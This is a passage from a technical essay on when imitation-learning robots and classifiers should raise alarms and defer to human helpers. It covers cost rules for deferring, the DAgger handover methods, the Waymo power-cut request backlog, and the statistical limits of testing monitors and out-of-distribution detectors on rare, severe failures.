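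The tests covered eight language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, so the results may not hold for current models. One set of 385 questions asked about Americans' opinions, and each question had at least 400 human answers. Another set of 412 came from an online math platform for schools, with at least 100 answers each. On held-out questions, the estimated error rates were close to or below their targets.

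Huang and colleagues interpret $k/C$ as the number of people a model is worth. For 95% intervals, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on the opinion questions, the most of any model. On the math questions, no model was worth more than about 20.

These numbers are less reassuring than they seem. The experiments used a more cautious formula than the one above, which gives much wider intervals for the same $k$. On the opinion scale, which ran from $-1$ to $1$, a value of 58 people gives an interval of about $\pm 0.55$ if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. That interval covers more than half of the scale. With the same spread, an ordinary survey of 58 people would have a margin of about $\pm 0.13$, and a survey of only about three people would have a margin of $\pm 0.55$. For math, a value of 20 gives a margin of at least 52 percentage points on the share of students who answer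 correctly, which is almost no information.

### When the interval carries over to a new question

The guarantee requires the new question to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, as if all were drawn at random from one question bank. The people, the language model and the prompting method must also stay the same. A sample size chosen on Americans' opinions comes with no guarantee for another country or for math problems. For GPT-4o, using the opinion survey's sample size for the math questions would give an interval less than half as wide as the one calibrated on math.

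Like the false-alarm limits from conformal calibration, the guarantee holds only on average, here over questions. With $m$ calibration questions, the interval contains the human average with probability at least about $1 - \alpha - \sqrt{2/m}$. The opinion experiment used 231 calibration questions, so the proven coverage of a nominal 95% interval is only about 86%.

The method doesn't flag individual inputs. It selects one $k$ for all questions, and after that the interval depends only on the simulated answers. If someone adds a "not" to a survey question and the language model's answers don't change, the interval stays centered on the old answer and gets no wider.

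A few human answers to the new input can reveal a large change in behavior. Suppose the model predicts that half of people will press J, but a new instruction makes everyone press it. If the model were right, five people would all press J only once in 32 tries, and ten people only once in 1,024. Smaller differences take many more people to detect. If 60% of people press J instead of the predicted 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 200 people.

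## After the alarm: when and to whom to defer

An alarm is useful only if the machine then does something better than the imitator's next action. It can abstain, by declining to act or answer, or defer, by handing the decision to a person or a stronger system, as in Keller and colleagues' referral tests. While it waits for help, a physical machine also needs a safe fallback, a simple action that keeps the risk low without relying on the imitator.

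Stopping is the most common fallback. Lyu and colleagues suggest pausing the robot when its internal state looks abnormal, which is reasonable for an arm working at a table. But another vehicle may hit a car that stops in the middle of a junction, and a robot arm that cuts power to its motors may drop whatever it is holding. The car should clear the junction before it stops, and the arm should lower its load. Both actions require some competence in the situation that triggered the alarm.

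### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability of failure if the imitator carries on, $q$ the probability of failure if it defers, $L$ the loss from a failure and $c$ the cost of help. Carrying on costs $pL$ on average, and deferring costs $qL + c$. The machine should therefore defer when

$$(p-q)L > c.$$

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring in the same way, as the expert's error times a weight, plus a fixed amount.

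If a failure costs 10,000, help costs 1 and the helper never fails, the machine should defer whenever $p$, its own probability of failure, is above 0.0001. If the helper fails once in 1,000 times, the threshold rises to 0.0011. The probability of failure after deferring, $q$, also includes failures that happen while the machine waits for help. If a car has a 1 in 500 chance of a collision while it waits in a junction, it should carry on unless $p$ is above 0.0021, even if the helper is perfect.

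The designer has to find the score at which the failure probability passes 1 in 10,000, and a few dozen calibration runs can't show where that is. Suppose 50 runs stay below some score and none of them fails. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, almost 600 times the cut-off. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or three weeks of continuous operation if each run lasts a minute.

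The designer can still use the costs to judge a coarse threshold. At its most sensitive setting with both alarms required, FIPER caught 92% of failures and stopped 35% of successful runs. With the costs above and a perfect helper who can keep up with the requests, that setting is worth using if more than about one run in 26,000 fails, because a failure costs so much more than a request for help.

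### Risk-coverage curves

Engineers often can't put a number on $L$ or $c$. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, make this point about disengaging an autopilot, and they measure performance without using either number. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

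The test used an image classifier that was right about 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs. The classifier abstained when the highest probability it gave to any label fell below a threshold. Each threshold was set using about 5,000 images and tested on about 5,000 others.

| Limit on selective risk | Coverage | Measured selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
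| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% |

Each limit holds with 99.9% confidence for images from the same source. At the 1% limit, the classifier declined to label about a fifth of the images, though it would have labeled roughly three quarters of those correctly. The method can't certify much lower limits with only 5,000 images. Even if the classifier accepted all of them and made no errors, the formula would guarantee only that the risk is below about 0.19%, 19 times the cut-off of 0.0001.

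*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A designer can fix the acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Fixing coverage suits an operator whose staff can handle only a limited number of requests. Neither method accounts for what happens to the declined inputs.

### Learning to defer

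Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train the model to minimize the errors of the whole system, including those the helper makes after a deferral. In their example, a model is poor at detecting an unpigmented type of skin cancer. An abstaining model would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They prove that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the helper's expected loss is the same on every input. In that case, the cost rule reduces to a single cut-off for $p$.

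Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for a classifier when every error costs the same and help is free. The classifier should defer when its most probable label is less likely to be right than the helper's answer. They train a network to do this by adding "defer" as an extra label. If $y$ is the correct label and $m$ the helper's answer, the loss is

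$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}},$$

where $p_y$ and $p_{\text{defer}}$ are the probabilities the network gives to the correct label and to deferring. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the helper was right and 0 otherwise, so the network gets credit for deferring only when the helper was right.

Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and the helper is right 90% of the time on such images. The loss is lowest when the network's outputs for "cat", "dog" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.9, which gives 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. The network defers because "defer" has the highest output. If the helper were right only 60% of the time, "cat" would have the highest output.

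Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated helper that drew its answer for each image from those of about 50 real people. The helper alone was right 95.2% of the time. The best version of the combined system was right 96.3% of the time and passed only 48% of the images to the helper. A simpler method trained a classifier and a separate predictor of the helper's accuracy, then compared their confidence. It reached 95.1%, no better than the helper alone.

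These figures also imply that the helper was right on only about 93% of the images it received. Images that are hard for a network tend to be hard for people too, so a designer who uses the helper's average accuracy will probably underestimate $q$ on the inputs the helper receives.

Learning to defer requires records of the helper's decisions and of the correct ones. If nobody recorded any driving in snow, the system has no data on how well the imitator or the helper drives in it. Helpers may also have different strengths, and later work, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), considers experts who vary.

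### Handing over and taking back control

A robot also has to decide when to take control back. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger uses the same threshold in both directions, so a robot near the threshold can switch back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the resulting burden on the helper as

$$B = \ell\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $\ell$ is the time each switch takes and $D$ is the number of actions the helper performs, with one action per unit of time. If a switch takes 5 units, ten interventions of two actions each cost 120 units, while two interventions of ten actions each cost 40.

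Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger hands control to the helper when the predicted difference between the robot's action and the helper's exceeds a threshold. Once the helper is in control, the robot compares the helper's actual actions with those it would have taken, and takes control back only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. In three simulated movement tasks, this reduced the number of switches during training by 46% to 79% compared with SafeDAgger.

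Hoque and colleagues then used both rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person as the helper. The table gives totals over ten trials per method.

| Rule | Trials completed | Switches | Helper's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

With SafeDAgger's rule, the robot often took back control too early and ran out of time. LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because no alarm went off when the robot's action differed greatly from the helper's, which a better rule for taking back control can't correct.

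### A budget of interruptions

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the user specify how often the robot may ask for help. The robot hands over control if either of two scores is too high. One is the disagreement within an ensemble, and the other, called risk, is one minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal, with later successes counting for less. The risk score addresses the bottleneck problem that Menda and colleagues raised, because it can be high in a narrow passage that is familiar but difficult.

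If the budget for handovers is 1% of time steps, the thresholds for disagreement and risk are each set at the value that the score exceeded in 1% of the states the robot visited earlier. The robot takes control back when its risk is below the median and its action is close to the helper's. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, disagreement triggered a handover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The total was nearly twice the budget because each threshold was set using the full 1%.

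After training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs without help, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 11 for LazyDAgger and 17 for SafeDAgger. HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in, also succeeded in all 20.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots at once. With every method except HG-DAgger, they also played a memory card game whenever no robot needed them. The table gives averages per session.

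| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Robot idle time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people helped less often but completed more tasks. People using HG-DAgger watched all three robots continuously, but completed no more tasks than people using LazyDAgger, who answered requests for help and played cards in between.

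The robot stays within its query budget only while new states resemble earlier ones. In an unfamiliar building, the disagreement score could exceed its threshold at nearly every step, so the robot would ask for help almost continuously.

### Experts the agent has never met

In the tests so far, the robot's policy, its thresholds or both came from data that included the helper's actions. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an agent that has mastered its training tasks, then faces harder ones alongside an expert it has never worked with. At each step, either the agent or the expert acts. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), covers 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for every step the expert takes and averages the results over several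 penalty sizes.

The designer has to set the threshold without access to the expert or the harder tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the problem on the training tasks, where a deliberately undertrained copy stands in for the agent and the agent stands in for the expert, and choose the threshold that works best. In most environments, a threshold chosen with full knowledge of the test conditions did little better.

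No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a frequency chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Scores based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than a novelty detector in 10 environments.

In 10 environments, a rule that learned from the real expert and the real test tasks did substantially better than the best of these methods. This only partly supports Danesh and colleagues' conclusion that one threshold on one score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask, because the better rule was more flexible but also had information that no real system would have in advance. The experts were also programs that responded instantly, for a fixed penalty per step.

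### Reaction time, attention and queues

The proofs for the conservative imitator don't account for the time human helpers need to notice an alarm, understand the situation and act. An alarm two seconds before a collision is too late for a helper who needs five seconds. Lowering the alarm threshold usually makes alarms earlier but also causes more false ones.

False alarms can make the helper less reliable. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises an alarm on 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so a helper who always replies "carry on" is right 11 times out of 12. But that helper also prevents none of the failures, so $q$ equals $p$ in the cost rule and asking is never worthwhile.

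Hoque and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent switching makes it hard for people to understand a robot's situation well enough to help. In their own study, people reported more frustration and mental load with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them most, than with LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. But each session lasted only 350 steps, too short to show how people respond after weeks of mostly false alarms.

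Helpers can also receive too many requests at once. If 100 cars share one helper, each car asks once every 200 minutes and each answer takes a minute, the helper is busy half the time. If something makes every car ask four times as often, two requests arrive each minute but the helper can answer only one. After half an hour, 30 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 30 minutes. Staffing for the average rate works only if the cars' problems are mostly unrelated.

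### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and turned off traffic lights along major roads. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo published an account three days later. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice.

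The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many sent confirmation requests at around the same time. Waymo acknowledges that the requests formed a backlog and that slow responses sometimes added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

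The case is evidence about deferral rather than imitation. Waymo doesn't say how much of its driving system learned from human drivers. It says the system is "designed to handle" dark signals, which suggests that at least this behavior wasn't left to imitation. Waymo also doesn't give the number of requests, the number of helpers or the waiting times.

The cost rule helps explain what went wrong. The cost of help rises when a queue forms and each waiting car blocks a street. If it rises from 1 to 50, with the same loss of 10,000 and a perfect helper, the cut-off rises from 0.0001 to 0.005. A car that keeps the old cut-off then asks too often, and each unnecessary request lengthens the queue.

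Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively". This seems sensible, because it can save hundreds of cars from sending helpers the same question, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo doesn't report how often a helper's answer changed what a car did, so we can't tell from its account how much safety those checks added.

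The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Faster answers wouldn't have helped a car that couldn't reach its helpers. The article warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck. A car that loses its connection in a junction has to get out of the way using only its own software.

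## How far test results show that rare, severe failures are caught

Detection rates for monitors usually come from tests where failure is common. In FIPER's simulated tasks, more than half of the runs failed. The worst failures in use, such as a robot arm striking a person, should be very rare, and a high average detection rate on common failures is weak evidence that a monitor will catch them.

### False alarms when danger is rare

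Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, or 100 out of 100,000, and a monitor matches FIPER's rates at its most sensitive setting, a true-positive rate of 0.92 and a true-negative rate of 0.65. The table also shows what happens if the true-negative rate improves and the true-positive rate stays the same.

| True-negative rate | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
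|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 92 | 8 | 34,965 | 0.3% |
| 0.99 | 92 | 8 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 92 | 8 | 100 | 48% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer failures. FIPER's constant threshold raised the true-negative rate to 0.87 but lowered the true-positive rate to 0.59. A conformal threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% also needs at least 999 successful calibration runs, and VLA-TuG's calibration sets had 66 to 90.

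A monitor whose alarms are almost all false can still be useful. In the first row, the risk among runs without an alarm is about 1 in 8,100, compared with 1 in 1,000 without a monitor. But if a helper needs a minute to check each alarm, catching the 92 failures takes about 584 hours, and the helper has to stay attentive through roughly 380 false alarms for every real one.

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the monitor catches dangerous runs as often as it catches a badly stacked block, and testing that assumption requires dangerous runs.

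### How many dangerous runs a test needs

If a monitor misses 1% of dangerous runs, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent ones is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1% therefore needs about 300 dangerous runs with no misses. If the monitor misses one, the tester needs 473 runs, and if it misses two, 628.

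Tests on real robots have been far smaller. Sentinel caught all 10 failures in the chair-pushing task, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. FIPER caught both failures caused by a twisted rope, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%.

If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 299 dangerous runs takes about 299,000 runs, or about seven months of continuous operation at one minute per run. Testers would not let a robot injure people to complete the sample, so they have to stage or simulate dangerous situations.

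Staged runs are often not independent. Suppose a tester sets up ten situations, such as a hand reaching across the table, and repeats each one 30 times. If the monitor tends to catch either every repetition of a situation or none, the 300 runs provide only about as much evidence as ten independent runs. Catching all of them would then show only that the monitor misses less than about 26% of such situations, and only if the ten were a fair sample. In practice, testers choose the situations rather than drawing them at random from the things that go wrong in kitchens. Xu and colleagues, for example, chose two reasonable tests, raising a camera by 10 cm and swapping a towel for a green one.

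### Grading failures by the harm they do

The usual measures of a monitor's performance count every failure equally. Suppose that in 98 of 100 failed runs the robot drops a block, and in the other two it strikes a person. If a monitor scores all the runs with dropped blocks above every successful run and both runs with strikes below every successful run, its AUROC is 0.98. With a threshold just above the highest score of any successful run, it catches 98% of failures with no false alarms but misses both strikes.

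A severity-weighted miss rate would show the problem:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the harm done in failed run $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the monitor missed it and 0 otherwise. If a strike counts as 1,000 dropped blocks, the weighted miss rate is 95%. But the result depends almost entirely on two runs. If the monitor had caught one of the strikes, it would be 48%. Weighting therefore doesn't reduce the number of severe cases a test needs. It is probably more informative to report the number of cases and the number of misses separately for each grade of harm, which also avoids having to agree on how many dropped blocks equal an injury.

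The main results for FIPER, FAIL-Detect and VLA-TuG don't grade failures in this way. VLA-TuG comes closest, because it also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming. Podolinsky and colleagues point out that these kinds carry different risks, and suggest choosing a response to suit the riskiest of the three most likely.

The predictions are not yet accurate enough to rely on for this. In the simulated benchmark, VLA-TuG was scored on the share of failures of each kind that it identified correctly, averaged over the kinds. On new tasks, its score was up to 79% higher than the score from always guessing the most common kind. If all ten kinds occur in the test, always guessing one kind scores 10%, so VLA-TuG's best score is only about 18%. On a new real-robot task, the improvement was 8%.

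The failure types describe what went wrong with the movement, not who or what it harmed. A "placement failure" could mean putting a bowl in the wrong half of a dish rack or leaving a pan of hot oil at the edge of a table.

The study's measure of early warning also gives little weight to the low false-alarm rates that matter when danger is rare. Rates below 1% make up only a fortieth of the range it averages over, so a monitor that caught nothing at those rates could still score 97.5%.

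### Rankings that change with the shift

A tester could worry less about which changes to stage if monitors that did well on staged changes also did well on others. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from image classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a shared benchmark for about 40 methods of detecting unfamiliar images. It divides these images into "near" ones, which resemble the familiar images or are hard to tell from them, and "far" ones, which are easier to tell apart. The table gives AUROCs for four scores that work on an already trained network. One of these, ASH, alters the network's internal activity before computing a score.

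| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Highest label probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

ASH is the worst of the four methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The two tests used different networks as well as different images, but a designer who changes robots will often change both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently performs best.

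Training on novel examples didn't solve this either. Training a classifier of 200 ImageNet categories to be unsure about the other 800 raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 on near images but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.89 on far ones. Li and colleagues found a similar limit with their "anything else" category.

Researchers disagree on what a detector should flag. In one version of OpenOOD, a blurred photograph of a dog counts as familiar if dogs are a familiar category, and Zhang and colleagues report that this version is a significant challenge for every method. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates detectors on similar changes but counts them as unfamiliar, because they can make a network unreliable. Flagging the blurred dog would therefore be an error in the first test but correct in the second. For an imitator, an alarm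 is correct only if the blur leads the imitator to act badly, which neither test measures.

In a later audit, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) examined worst-case as well as average results. They tested seven detectors on 17 collections of familiar images, using models that compare an image with a list of category names. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, every detector missed at least 89% of unfamiliar images for at least one collection. Changing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

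They explain the reversals by two kinds of evidence, level and sharpness. Let $\ell_c$ be the similarity between an image and category $c$. The level is the highest similarity, $\max_c \ell_c$, and the sharpness is how far the highest similarity is above the average, $\max_c \ell_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c$. Similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 have a higher level than 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 but the same sharpness, so a score that uses only sharpness can't distinguish between the two sets.

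On photographs of birds, a level score separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. It missed about 2% of the unfamiliar images, while a sharpness score missed 23%. On satellite images, the sharpness score was close to chance because even the familiar images did not clearly match any category name. On ImageNet, the sharpness score did better than the level score.

De la Jara and colleagues propose a combined detector that flags an image if the original score, the level or the sharpness is unusually low. This reduced one detector's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5% and another's from 38.1% to 28.8%. The combined detector needs no examples of unfamiliar images, but it still misses nearly a third of them on average, which makes it a poor final safeguard. They recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and testing again whenever the familiar data or the model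 changes.

### Robustness tests of vision-language-action models

Rankings of detection methods change for robot policies too. In Lee and Har's tests, perturbing the policy's weights worked better than random network distillation in simulation but worse on a real robot. Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated benchmark, LIBERO-X, allows a more systematic comparison across three degrees of novelty. The table gives their early-warning measure in percent, where chance performance is about 20 or less. The column for familiar tasks gives a range because each comparison had its own set of familiar tasks.

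| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64–71 | 31 | 22 | 16 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 63–65 | 40 | 41 | 30 |
| SAFE, simple network | 54–59 | 42 | 46 | 24 |
| VLA-TuG | 67–68 | 40 | 47 | 39 |
| STAC | 21–26 | 28 | 29 | 22 |

The Mahalanobis distance was one of the best on familiar tasks but the worst of these five on new skills. SAFE's simple network did slightly better than its recurrent one on new combinations but clearly worse on new skills. STAC did almost as well on new tasks as on familiar ones, possibly because it isn't trained on failure labels, but it was never much better than chance. On the real robot, VLA-TuG's score fell from 48 on familiar tasks to 26 on a new one, and the score of SAFE's recurrent version fell from 45 to 25.

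These results are evidence about new tasks and skills, and the operator usually knows in advance when a skill is new. They are not evidence about unexpected events, such as a child running into the kitchen. They do show that a monitor's results on familiar tasks can be a very poor guide to its results elsewhere, so a high score at detecting dropped blocks is little reassurance that the monitor will detect collisions.

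### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method could detect all kinds of novelty after training only on familiar data. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the share of familiar inputs that detector $h$ flags and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses. If a share $\rho$ of inputs in use is unfamiliar, the detector's overall error rate is

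$$R_\rho(h) = (1-\rho)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \rho R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Detection is learnable if some training method's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible for its class of detectors as the amount of familiar data grows. The excess error must stay within a single bound that shrinks to zero and holds for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions and every $\rho$.

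A necessary condition is that

$$\inf_h R_\rho(h) = (1-\rho)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \rho \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $\inf$ means the lowest value that detectors in the class can approach. The right-hand side allows a different detector for each term. A detector that accepts everything makes the first term zero, and one that flags everything makes the second zero. So if the class contains both, it must also contain detectors that come arbitrarily close to making no errors of either kind.

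This fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose one image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, as might happen with glasses whose cracks don't show on camera. If $\rho$ is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, accepting the image adds $0.5\rho$ to the error rate and flagging it adds $0.1(1-\rho)$, so flagging is better only when $\rho$ is above 1/6. The familiar data contain no information about $\rho$. So if every kind of novelty is possible, detection isn't learnable for any class of detectors that can both accept and flag.

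Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

1. For every input, the class contains some detector that flags it.
2. The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way.
3. There is no limit to how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

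Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. This makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but it doesn't help here, because unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones.

The third condition doesn't hold if there are finitely many possible inputs, as with digital images. Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network can then learn to detect novelty if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility result to AUROC. For scores that can rank any chosen input as the least familiar, the extended result applies once the number of possible inputs reaches $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the comparisons the scores can make. Even with $d$ at a million, that is about 460 million inputs, far fewer than the roughly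 $10^{7398}$ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### Whether the shifts that matter are restricted

The theorems allow unfamiliar inputs of almost any kind, but a deployed robot encounters a narrower range. A warehouse robot encounters worn labels, dirty lenses and new boxes, not arbitrary arrangements of pixels. Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some distance $\tau$ apart, provided the inputs are bounded and the class of detectors is suitable.

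Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) develop this reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the unknown distributions. Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. It becomes learnable if they are more than $\tau$ apart, or if they don't overlap and the familiar distributions all have suitably smooth densities. They suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

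For inputs more than $\tau$ apart, the method amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a recorded one. If the assumption holds, it never accepts an unfamiliar input. But it can raise many false alarms until the recordings cover the familiar inputs, which can take a very long time. For example, a space ten times as wide as $\tau$ in each of ten dimensions contains ten billion cells of width $\tau$. Under the weaker definition, nobody can fix a limit in advance on how many recordings the method will need.

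The reply is fairly convincing for large, foreseeable changes. A blocked lens or a switched-off light produces inputs far from the recordings, and a tester can stage several hundred cases of each. The reply is weaker for many severe cases, because the harm a change can do depends little on how far it moves the input. A hand at the edge of the picture may change fewer pixels than new wallpaper, and a score that isn't sensitive to the hand puts the two scenes at nearly the same distance from the recordings. If the threshold $\tau$ is small enough to catch the hand, the monitor also flags the wallpaper. A crack that no camera can show doesn't change the input at all, so the monitor can't detect it.

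The theorems concern detectors that learn only from familiar data and must recognize everything unfamiliar, so they don't rule out catching such cases by other means. A force sensor can stop the arm on contact whether or not the scene is novel. A probe trained on recorded collisions uses information that the theorems' detectors lack, though only about similar collisions.

Restricting the shifts also requires someone to list them, and the list gets less representative as engineers act on it. Suppose 90 of every 100 severe failures come from listed changes and 10 from unlisted ones, and a monitor catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 86.5 in total. If engineers then use the list to retrain the robot and prevent 80 of the listed failures, the monitor catches 10.5 of the remaining 20, or about half. The robot is safer, since missed severe failures fall from 13.5 to 9.5, but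 a test on the listed changes would still give a detection rate of 95%.
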